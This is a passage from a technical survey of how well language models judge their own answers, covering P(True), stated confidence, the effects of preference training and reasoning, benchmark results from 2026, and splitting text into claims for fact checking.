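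For example, a question about someone's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. Suppose a model has learned 80% of the birthdays people ask about and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for the other 20%. Each date for one of those unknown birthdays has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the sorting test rejects the right date along with the wrong ones. The test therefore misclassifies 20% of the valid answers, which make up half of the mix, so the sorting error is 10%. δ is zero because 80% of both the model's output and the training text is above the threshold. The inequality gives a writing error of at least 19.7%, and the true figure is 19.9%.

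The result holds for any pretrained model, but the bound is useful only when δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small. If the total probability above the threshold were too high or too low, rescaling it would improve the model's predictions, and training tends to make such improvements. Reinforcement learning has a different objective and can increase δ. Their paper reprints OpenAI's charts of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after.

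### What the inequality leaves open

Much of the factor of two arises because random guessing does better with two options than with 365, so the factor doesn't mean that models are twice as good at judging. A model that knows no birthdays gets 99.7% of them wrong when it writes and 50% wrong when it sorts. The inequality holds, but the model is at chance on both tasks. Kalai and colleagues have a related theorem for questions with *C* choices and one right answer, which compares the writing error with the lowest sorting error that any model of the same type could achieve. There the factor is 2(1 − 1/*C*), which is 1.5 for four choices and 1 for two.

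The wrong answers in the sorting test are also random ones, whereas a self-grader has to judge the errors its own model makes. Take a second model that has learned the same 80% of birthdays but is certain of one wrong date for everyone else. Its writing error is 20% and its sorting error is 10%, almost the same as the first model's. If we apply the threshold to the answers each model actually writes, the results are opposite. The first model's wrong dates all fall below the threshold, so we catch every one. The second model's wrong dates have a probability of 1, so we catch none. (The inequality isn't violated, because δ for the second model is 0.2 and the bound falls to about zero.)

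This is the earlier distinction between errors from sampling and errors in the weights. Two models can have the same error rates in writing and sorting and still differ completely in how many of their mistakes they could find by grading themselves. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) cites the inequality as theoretical support for P(True), but the inequality doesn't provide that support, because its threshold applies to the probability of the answer itself and not to P(True).

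### Facts seen only once

Kalai and colleagues use the same framework to explain why the share of facts seen once in training predicts the error rate. Suppose a training text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's four times, Marie Curie's four times, and two local councillors' once each. Two of the ten mentions, or 20%, are of people who appear only once. The chance that the next mention is of someone new is then also about 20%, according to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The estimate treats the people mentioned once as a sign of how many others the text narrowly missed.

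If the model answers a question about someone who never appeared in the training text, it will almost certainly be wrong, so most of the predicted errors are about such people. The councillors are useful for estimating how many people are missing from the text. The prediction would still hold even if a model memorised both councillors' birthdays.

The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and that the model may also say "I don't know". If *s* is the share of the *N* training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, then with a probability of at least 99%

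$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

With *s* at 20%, 100 million examples and no miscalibration, a model gets at least 18.0% of birthdays wrong. This lower bound drops to 7.7% with a million examples, and with ten thousand it is negative and therefore uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate of about *s* or less, so for large training sets *s* is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

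Few facts are as arbitrary as birthdays. A model that has never read about Callow Ferry could still guess from the name that the town is on the water. The theorem applies better to the year the bridge opened, which the model couldn't infer from the name.

### Choosing the best of several answers

If judging answers were easier than writing them, a model should be able to improve its answers by writing several and picking the best. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 14 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and several sizes of Llama. Each model wrote several answers to a question, then saw them together and chose one. The researchers compared the chosen answer's score with that of a random answer from the same set.

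Models rarely did better by choosing among their own answers than by picking one at random. The paper reports no statistically significant gain in 54 of 56 comparisons. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 79.9% for random answers to 80.1% for chosen ones with GPT-4 Turbo, and from 67.1% to 69.2% with GPT-3.5, but fell from 37.1% to 20.2% with the smallest Llama-2 model. Without that model, the average change on TriviaQA is +0.2 points instead of −1.0. Adding more examples or written reasoning to the prompt made little difference.

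The lack of a gain is partly due to the test's design, because choosing among a model's answers to a question can't change the score if they are all right or all wrong. Jiang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 so that the answers would all be fairly probable, which probably also made them similar. The stronger models did tend to gain slightly, consistent with the trend Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022.

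When Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong answers on TriviaQA with correct answers to other questions, the models did much better than random selection at choosing among the answers. This fits the finding that smaller models' answers are easier to grade. The models could reject obviously wrong answers but had trouble rejecting their own plausible mistakes.

*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's judgments of answers match the answers it generates. In the paper's opening example, from September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, then labelled "7+8=15" false. For trivia, the researchers asked a model to write one correct and one misleading answer, then showed it both and asked which was correct. GPT-4 picked the answer it had offered as correct 95% of the time, and Alpaca-30B, a smaller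 open model, did so 80% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. On arithmetic puzzles in which the model had to change one number to reach a target, GPT-4's consistency was only 62%.

The 95% looks much better than any of Jiang and colleagues' results, but the task is easier. Here the model has just made up the misleading answer to be wrong, while Jiang and colleagues used answers the model had given when trying to be correct. Agreement is also a weaker standard than accuracy, since a model that is sure of the wrong date can agree with itself every time.

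### Why P(True) can work when choosing doesn't

Choosing an answer means comparing answers to the same question, whereas P(True) is usually scored across many questions. Suppose a model answers an easy question five times, always correctly, and grades each answer 0.9. It then answers a hard question five times, once correctly, and grades each answer 0.3. Across both questions, the grades separate most of the correct answers from the incorrect ones, but they can't identify the correct answer to the hard question.

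The six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher grade in 20 pairs and the other four are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives an AUROC of 22/24, or 0.92. Keeping only answers graded above 0.5 raises accuracy from 60% to 100%. The grades reflect which question is hard, but they don't help pick the right answer to it, because all five of its answers have the same grade.

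This may be enough for a list of facts. The user in the Callow Ferry example wants to know which claims to check, and a grader that gives low grades to every obscure date will flag the doubtful ones. It will also flag correct dates, and won't suggest the right year. Jiang and colleagues' result is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a model to correct its own answers without outside help.

### Measurements from 2026

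Several studies from 2026 measure P(True) on newer models, with results from near perfect to worse than chance. Phalod tested five small open models on multiple-choice questions, counting the option with the highest average token probability as the model's answer and then asking the same model whether that answer was correct. In the table, the results for school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and TruthfulQA are Phalod's. The TriviaQA results come from *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), and the result for questions about tables comes from *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026).

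| Model | Questions | AUROC of P(True) | AUROC of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.886 | 0.555 (answer probability) |
| Qwen-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.667 | 0.593 (answer probability) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.494 | 0.614 (answer probability) |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | TruthfulQA | 0.363 | 0.562 (answer probability) |
| DeepSeek | TriviaQA | 0.920 | 0.956 (stated confidence) |
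| Claude Sonnet | TriviaQA | 0.959 | 0.937 (stated confidence) |
| Gemini | Tables | 0.507 | 0.812 (stated confidence) |

TruthfulQA is hard for self-grading because its wrong answers are popular beliefs, and models have probably learned many of them in training. TinyLlama gave the wrong answer a higher grade than the right one in nearly two thirds of pairs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B was trained on the outputs of a model that reasons at length before answering, but P(True) takes the grade from the next token. That may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B did badly, though Phalod didn't test this.

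Small changes in wording can also matter. When Phalod rewrote the grading prompt as an instruction to audit the answer, Qwen-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.548 to 0.620, slightly above the 0.611 achieved by the model's answer probabilities. On TruthfulQA, the total probability of an answer, without averaging over its tokens, often predicted correctness better than P(True), and it needs no second prompt.

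The TriviaQA results look excellent but rest on only 99 questions per model. DeepSeek got about 91% of them right, so its AUROC depends on just nine wrong answers. Its grades were also too low, averaging 0.78. Its Brier score of 0.132 is worse than the 0.083 it would have got by grading every answer 0.91. A similar combination of good ranking and poor calibration appeared in 2022, when the grades bunched around 50%.

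On tables, P(True) had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.61 for all three models in the study, which is close to chance. It isn't clear why P(True) fails there when the same Gemini model's stated confidence does well. But *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that self-evaluation separated right from wrong answers well on trivia and school maths for open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families. Because the results vary this much, a good score on trivia is a poor reason to trust P(True) on a different kind of claim. Testing it on a few hundred checked claims of that kind is a better guide than any published figure.

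### Training on the gap

If a model's verdicts are better than its answers, or better than the confidence it states, researchers can use the difference to train it without labelled data. Li and colleagues kept only the cases in which a model's answer and verdict agreed, then fine-tuned the model on both. This raised Alpaca-30B's consistency from 60% to 93%. Across six tasks, the quality of answers improved by 16% and the accuracy of verdicts by 6.3%. The small gain in verdict accuracy suggests that the model also came to agree with itself more often when it was wrong.

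Hedna and colleagues instead use P(True) to correct a model's stated confidence. They first had to deal with the tendency of small models to say "true" to almost anything. Their solution is to ask about alternatives too. For an open-ended question, the model generates four other plausible answers, and P(True) for the original answer *a* becomes a share of the total:

$$\text{Norm}(a) = \frac{e^{P(a)/\tau}}{e^{P(a)/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{4} e^{P(d_k)/\tau}}$$

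Here *P* is the raw P(True), $d_k$ is the *k*-th alternative and τ is a constant chosen for each model. Suppose the model gives 0.80 to 1871 as the year the bridge opened, and between 0.75 and 0.79 to each of four other years. With τ at 0.7, the researchers' value for Llama 3.2-3B, the normalised grade for 1871 is 0.21, about the chance of picking the right date at random from five.

The model then answers a stream of 2,000 questions, stating its confidence in each answer. When the kind of question changes, the system starts comparing the stated confidence with the normalised grade. If they differ by more than one step on a ten-step scale, the system adjusts a small set of added weights to move the stated confidence towards the grade, aiming for a change of at most 7.5 percentage points each time. An unmodified copy of the model supplies the grades, so the training can't distort them.

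For Llama 3.2-3B, the calibration error was 0.170 for stated confidence and only slightly lower, at 0.161, for raw P(True). Normalising P(True) lowered its error to 0.065, and training the model lowered the error of its stated confidence to 0.050. Across four small models, training reduced the error of stated confidence by 56% to 78%. However, Hedna and colleagues chose these models because their normalised P(True) was already better calibrated than their stated confidence. The results therefore show that training can exploit this gap where it exists, but not how common the gap is.

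Better calibration may also worsen ranking. Hedna (2026) lists this trade-off as a limitation in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, a master's thesis on the same method. The published formula squeezes the grades together. With τ at 0.7 and four alternatives, an answer with a raw P(True) of 1 gets a normalised grade of only 0.51, even if every alternative gets 0. The average grade can still match the accuracy of a model that is right about half the time, but a user who keeps only claims graded 0.9 or above would keep none.

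## Asking for confidence in words and numbers

P(True) requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial models don't expose. An alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence. It can answer with a percentage, a phrase from a fixed list ("almost certain", "likely", "almost no chance"), or several guesses with a probability for each.

A model generates a written percentage the same way it generates the rest of its answer. If it answers that Callow Ferry's bridge opened in 1871 and adds "85%", P(True) for that date could still be 0.35, because nothing forces the two figures to agree. The 85% may carry information about whether the date is right, but it also depends on which numbers usually follow such a request in the training text and which replies later training rewarded.

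### The case for asking, from 2023

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence for stated confidence. The researchers tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. Since most of these models did not expose their token probabilities, the researchers estimated them by asking each question ten times and taking the share of the most common answer. The table compares the calibration error of this estimate with that of the percentages the models wrote.

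| Model | Questions | Sampled probability | One guess with a percentage | Four guesses with percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | TriviaQA | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| ChatGPT | SciQ | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| ChatGPT | TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4 | SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

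Asking for four guesses often cut the error by more than half. Psychologists have found that people also become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Another, simpler reason may be that four probabilities for competing answers shouldn't add up to more than 1, which leaves less room for the top one.

The advantage remained after a correction that fits one parameter to each method. ChatGPT's corrected error on SciQ was 0.180 for the sampled probability and 0.051 for four guesses. But ranking hardly improved. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. On TriviaQA, this area rose from 0.869 to 0.896 for ChatGPT and from 0.950 to 0.959 for GPT-4. For Llama-2, asking for a single percentage lowered the area from 0.865 to 0.793.

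Phrases such as "likely" worked about as well as numbers on TriviaQA, but researchers have to assign each phrase a probability. Tian and colleagues first used probabilities from a survey of 123 people. They then replaced these with the share of ChatGPT's answers that were right when it used each phrase. On SciQ, this lowered the calibration error from 0.166 to 0.064, so ChatGPT did not use the phrases the way people do.

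### Round numbers and the choice of scale

Models use very little of a 0–100 confidence scale. When Dai and Wang asked six models to give their confidence as a whole number in that range, each model used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common made up 78% to 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 for 42% of the questions and was right on 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

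A user who wanted a set of Gemini's answers that was at least 90% correct couldn't get one by raising the threshold, because no threshold can separate answers tied at a grade of 100.

The figures for Gemini are hard to reconcile, though. Its overall accuracy was 78%, so an answer graded 100 was hardly more likely to be right than average, yet its reported AUROC is 0.79. If all the questions formed a single pool, the AUROC could be at most about 0.57 given the other figures. Dai and Wang averaged over three datasets, which may explain part of the gap between 0.57 and 0.79.

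Dai and Wang also changed the scale. Every model had its highest meta-d′ on a scale from 0 to 20, where GPT-5.2 scored 1.92 instead of 1.84. This is weaker evidence for the shorter scale than it seems, because they calculated meta-d′ with cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.95, which are close to the confidence values the models give most often. A new scale can move many answers across a cut-off without improving the ranking as a whole.

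Unusual ranges clearly made the models' confidence ratings worse. With a scale from 60 to 100, the models kept writing numbers near the top, and GPT-5.2's meta-d′ fell to 1.38. With a scale from 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's numbers were well outside the range, and more than half of every model's replies were still multiples of five. A model that formed an estimate and then converted it to the scale should work with any range, so a good part of what these models write seems to come from a habit of using certain numbers.

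### Agreeing with whatever the prompt proposes

A grader may also give a claim a high grade simply because the claim is in its prompt. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) calls this suggestibility. In its example, a model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and the same to the claim that he was born in 1990.

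The researchers tested for this with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The model generated ten candidate answers to each question and judged each one separately using the P(True) method. The researchers then added up the probabilities it gave to "Yes". Since only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 1, but it often did, even for questions the model answered correctly. Both the mean and the median total were higher for questions it answered wrongly, so a high total is a sign that the model's answer may be wrong. The researchers found that confidence written as a number has the same problem and benefits from the same remedy.

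The remedy is to divide the grader's confidence in a claim by the total of its confidence in that claim and in each rival. Suppose the grader gives 0.8 to "the bridge opened in 1871", 0.7 to 1874 and 0.5 to 1868. The corrected grade for 1871 is 0.8/2.0, or 0.40. If "the station closed in 1964" also gets 0.8 but its two rivals get 0.1 each, the total is 1.0 and the grade stays at 0.8. Because claims with the same raw grade can get different corrected grades, this method can change the ranking, unlike a fixed adjustment to all grades.

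Rivals that a model generates itself are not always proper alternatives. "In 1874" and "in the year 1874" are the same claim, and "in the 1870s" doesn't conflict with 1871 at all. Wang and Stengel-Eskin therefore use a small separate model that estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. For a claim $c_0$ with raw confidence *f* and a set of rivals *C*, the corrected grade is

$$\frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c \in C} f(c)\, u(c)\, k(c)\right)}$$

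The weight *u* corrects for overlap among the rivals. It is 1 divided by the sum of the probabilities that each rival in the set, including *c* itself, implies *c*. Two wordings of the same date therefore get a weight of one half each and together count once. The weight *k* is the estimated probability that *c* and the original claim contradict each other, averaged over both directions, so it is close to zero for "in the 1870s".

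Suppose the rivals for 1871 also include "in the year 1874" at 0.7 and "in the 1870s" at 0.9. The weights keep the grade at 0.40, whereas without them it would drop to 0.8/3.6, or 0.22. The maximum in the formula stops the correction from raising a grade when the rivals' values are very low. For example, a claim at 0.6 whose rivals total 0.1 stays at 0.6.

These weights were essential. On TriviaQA, the correction reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.240 to 0.171 with the weights, but increased it to 0.358 without them.

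The full method averages the corrected grade with the share of repeated answers that match the original. The table lists the calibration error, then the AUROC. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for frontier models. The starting point for GPT-4.1's written numbers is a prompt for several guesses with percentages.

| Model and questions | Starting point | Divided by the total | Averaged with repeated answers |
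|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, token probabilities | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.097 / 0.879 |
| GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, token probabilities | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.164 / 0.729 | 0.089 / 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, written numbers | 0.338 / 0.632 | 0.213 / 0.607 | 0.161 / 0.605 |

With token probabilities, the method improved both calibration and ranking. With GPT-4.1's written numbers, it improved calibration but made the ranking slightly worse. With Gemini 2.5 Flash's written numbers, the full method improved both, lowering the calibration error on SimpleQA from 0.535 to 0.079 and raising the AUROC from 0.566 to 0.697. For both models, the full method ranked answers better with token probabilities than with written numbers.

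The correction also can't fix an error in the model's weights, such as the one about the bridge's engineer, because every rival birthplace gets a grade near zero and the false claim keeps its high grade. Hedna and colleagues' version of normalisation has the same limit and, unlike dividing by the total, doesn't allow grades above 0.9.

### What preference training does to the number

Reinforcement learning from human preferences usually trains a chat model to earn high scores from a second model, the reward model, which has learned to predict which of two answers people would choose. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident answers, the chat model learns to sound confident.

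*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached random confidence scores to answers and gave them to several reward models. All of the models tended to prefer answers with high scores, even when the answers were otherwise the same.

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model scored plain statements highest, with an average of 4.03, followed by statements with a phrase of certainty (0.82) and statements with a hedge (−1.86). The human ratings in the training data showed a dislike of hedging but no general preference for certainty. That dislike would be enough to teach a model to omit "I think" when it gives a doubtful date.

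*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open models before and after instruction tuning. The researchers gave the models four-choice exam questions from MMLU and asked for a percentage confidence in each option in turn. The calibration error of these written percentages rose for all six models, for example from 0.17 to 0.41 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.40 to 0.68 for Qwen3-30B. Because instruction tuning included both preference training and other fine-tuning, the comparison can't separate their effects.

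In these tests, written percentages were also worse than P(True) for every tuned model, whereas Tian and colleagues found the reverse for ChatGPT. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Tian and colleagues asked about each model's preferred answer, which was often right, but three quarters of the options in these tests were wrong. A model that gives high confidence to any claim would therefore have a large error here. If Qwen3-30B was overconfident throughout, its error of 0.68 means that its average confidence was about 93%, although only 25% of the options were correct.

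Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also varied who appeared to have given the answer, by putting the same option in either the model's own turn or the user's message. Confidence was higher when the option was in the model's turn, by an average of 18 percentage points for written percentages and 27 for phrases. Position had this effect even though the model would not have chosen most of these options itself. This supports grading claims in a new conversation, where they appear in the user's message. In an earlier and possibly related result from Tian and colleagues, ChatGPT's calibration error on TriviaQA was 0.068 when it gave its answer and percentage together, and 0.131 when it gave the percentage in a later turn.

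### Reasoning before the number

Many newer models are trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), these reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable models without such training in 33 of 36 settings. This was true even on knowledge questions where the two kinds of model were about equally accurate, so the improvement didn't come only from getting more answers right.

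*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence on climate statements rose from 6 points to 21 when its reasoning allowance was raised from 0 to 384 tokens. But the model's task was to estimate how confident human experts were in each statement, not to judge its own answers.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, ran a closer test by changing only the reasoning effort of GPT-5. Its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, so some reasoning helped and further reasoning did not.

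*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) suggests that models may be overconfident because the number they state follows the fluency of the reasoning before it. After writing two paragraphs in favour of 1871, for example, the model has a context that treats 1871 as right. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), however, found that longer chains of reasoning went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, most strongly in DeepSeek-R1. Models often reason for longer when a question is hard, and their stated confidence can reflect that difficulty. The safest conclusion is that training a model to reason tends to make its stated confidence more accurate, but giving it more time to reason may not.

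### Frontier models in 2026

ConfidenceBench, from July 2026, is the broadest recent test of confidence stated as a percentage. Its 200 private four-choice questions cover spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, words at given positions in well-known books, and facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered each question three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, at 0.367.

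ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare these scores with 0.1875, which is what a model gets by guessing at random and always saying 25%. Five of the fifteen did worse than that. For a strong model, however, this baseline is too easy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so always saying 83% would have scored 0.143, and its 0.103 is an improvement of 28%. The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105 with only 70.5% of answers right. A constant would have scored 0.208 there, so the tester's confidence was considerably more informative than Gemini's.

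Results are much worse on very hard questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and Scale AI, which runs its leaderboard, computes a calibration error from each model's stated confidence. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the figures for 18 February 2026:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 points |
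| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 points |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 points |

This error is calculated by squaring the gaps before averaging them, so large gaps count for more than they do in the usual calibration error. Wrong answer keys may also inflate it. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be incorrect. Still, errors of 46 points or more are far too large for a user to trust the percentages as stated.

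Tests of models from later in 2026 are narrower. In September, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on reading values from images of charts and tables, rather than on recall. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time but stated an average confidence of only 89%.

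*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 87 open conjectures in research mathematics. On average, the model gave itself a 62% chance of settling a conjecture, but it settled 10% of them. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the company's tests of its own model, also warns of "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

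### Biased, but not useless

Such results have led some researchers to dismiss stated confidence. Sánchez argues that models searching large sets of documents state the same confidence whether they are right or wrong, and recommends checking the evidence for each claim instead. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked six small models to rate their confidence in trivia answers from 0 to 100, then used the ratings to predict whether each answer was correct. They conclude that this barely beats always predicting the more common outcome.

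Their own results are more mixed. Asking the model raised the share of correct predictions only from 59.1% to 59.9% for Llama 2 13B, but from 56.7% to 72.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 69.9% to 78.9% for Llama 3 8B. The Llama 3 8B result was about as good as that of a classifier that Liu and colleagues trained on signals from inside the model.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest support for the view that stated confidence is biased but informative. The researchers registered their analysis in advance and tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time, but answers with higher confidence were clearly more likely to be right.

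The bias depended on difficulty. Most models were underconfident on easy science questions and overconfident on hard logic questions. To vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, the researchers had models guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, the models put their chance of being right at 34%, but the true chance was 10%. Psychologists see the same pattern in people. Noisy confidence estimates can produce it without any wish to look good, because they fall more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder.

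Subtracting nine points from every grade would therefore correct the average, but it would make the grades for easy claims less accurate and leave those for obscure claims far too high. A correction has to be based on checked claims that are about as difficult as the ones it will apply to. For facts about a small town, that means checking facts about other small towns, not trivia.

Stated confidence also ranks answers less reliably on obscure facts. Its AUROC was about 0.94 to 0.96 in the small TriviaQA test described earlier. On SimpleQA, Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked models to list several guesses with percentages and measured only 0.632 for GPT-4.1 and 0.566 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking the same questions repeatedly and counting how often the most common answer appeared gave 0.750 and 0.748. This takes several times as many calls, but for a fact like the bridge's opening date, asking for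 the year again is likely to reveal more than asking how sure the model is.

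## Checking lists of facts claim by claim

Unlike a single answer, a list or a biography is usually right in some places and wrong in others, so one grade for the whole passage doesn't show where the errors are. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write encyclopedia-style passages about 238 people, and annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences. Only 27% of the sentences were accurate, and 40% were entirely made up. The remaining 33% were on topic but contained something false, so even a grade for each sentence would not have shown which part was wrong.

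### From a paragraph to separate claims

Suppose a model writes: "Callow Ferry's bridge opened in 1871. Its engineer grew up in the town, which has a Thursday market." Checking this takes four steps:

1. Software, often a language model with its own prompt, splits the text into claims. Here there are three, about the date, the engineer and the market.
2. The software rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "Its engineer grew up in the town" becomes "The engineer of Callow Ferry's bridge grew up in Callow Ferry".
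3. A separate instance grades each claim. If one instance graded all three, its verdict on the date could influence its verdict on the engineer.
4. The user or the software keeps the claims with high grades and drops, checks or rewrites the rest.

Splitting a text into claims became common through FActScore, a measure that Min and colleagues published in 2023. It breaks a text into "atomic facts" and reports the share that an outside reference supports. FActScore therefore measures accuracy and isn't a form of self-grading, but it can supply the truth labels for testing a self-grader. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) quote a FActScore of 41.1% for biographies by InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions. The biographies averaged 26.3 facts each, of which about 11 were supported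 and 15 were not.

FActScore doesn't penalise omissions, so a model that writes only "Callow Ferry stands on a river" scores 100%. Any such score should be reported with the number of claims, just as accuracy above a threshold should be reported with the number of answers above it.

### What can go wrong in the splitting

A grader can only judge the claim it receives, and the splitting step may deliver a different claim from the one in the text.

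Sometimes a claim no longer makes clear what it refers to. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model to turn each fact into a question, and the model sometimes produces questions like "Who was the building named after?", which no grader can answer without knowing which building. A wrong reference is harder to notice than a missing one. If the text mentions an engineer and his brother and then continues "He died in 1880", the software may replace "He" with the wrong name. The grader then gives a sensible grade to a claim the model never made.

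A single claim may also still contain several facts. In the main example from Gupta and colleagues, a model writes that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006, and the software treats the three years as one fact. The last year should be 2022, so the whole group counts as false, including the two correct years. Splitting too finely can lose the connection between facts. "The station closed because the bridge was unsafe" might become "the station closed" and "the bridge was unsafe". Both could be true even if one did not cause the other, so checking them separately would not test the cause.

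Some statements depend too much on their context to be checked separately. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) checks legal, medical and research answers claim by claim but judges computer code as a whole. On its own, a function call looks made up, even if the model defined that function ten lines earlier.

Finally, the software has to select which statements to check. Fan and colleagues instruct theirs to skip any legal authority that the model names without saying what it holds. That suits their purpose, but a user would want to know about an invented court case in a "see also" list. Software can also check statements that the question didn't ask for. One model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, which was all the question asked for, but added that it dated from 1952. (Construction ran from 1871 to 1888.) The system built by Gupta and colleagues flagged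 the whole paragraph because of the wrong date. Reading a few dozen of the split claims next to the original text is a quick way to find most of these faults before trusting any grades.

### From claim grades to a score for the whole text

A user may want to know how likely it is that an entire list is correct. If a list has ten claims graded 0.95 each, multiplying the grades gives

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

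This assumes that the errors are independent, so that finding one tells us nothing about the others. Without that assumption, the grades $g_1, \dots, g_n$ only set limits:

$$1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-g_i) \;\le\; P(\text{all true}) \;\le\; \min_i g_i$$

Even if every grade is perfectly calibrated, the probability that all ten claims are true can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. It is 0.95 if the errors always occur together. For example, the model might have a 5% chance of confusing Callow Ferry with another town, which would make all ten claims false, and otherwise get everything right. The probability is 0.50 if a list never contains more than one error.

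GPT-3's passages about people suggest that errors cluster. Manakul and colleagues report a large peak of passages in which every sentence was entirely made up. The passages averaged eight sentences, and 40% of all sentences were entirely made up. If the errors had been independent, the chance of eight in a row would have been about 0.07% (0.4 to the eighth power), or less than one passage in 238. GPT-3 seems to have learned something about some people and nothing about others. A good grader would capture part of this pattern by giving low grades to every claim about an obscure person. The product of the grades will be wrong when errors share a cause that the grades don't reflect, such as confusing two towns.

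The expected number of true claims is safer to report. It is the sum of the grades, here 9.5, and it holds however the errors are related. Calibrated grades are enough to support an estimate of about half an error in this list, but the 60% chance that the list is perfect also depends on the errors being independent.

An average score is also easy to mistake for a probability. Gupta and colleagues average the scores of the facts in a sentence and call the result the probability that the sentence contains a hallucination. But a sentence with two correct facts and one false one gets 0.33, even though it certainly contains one.

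Clustering affects tests of calibration too. Fact-level calibration compares grades with frequencies over single claims rather than whole texts, but ten claims about one person carry less information than ten claims about ten people. If each text supplies *m* claims and the correctness of claims in the same text has a correlation of ρ, then *n* claims are worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

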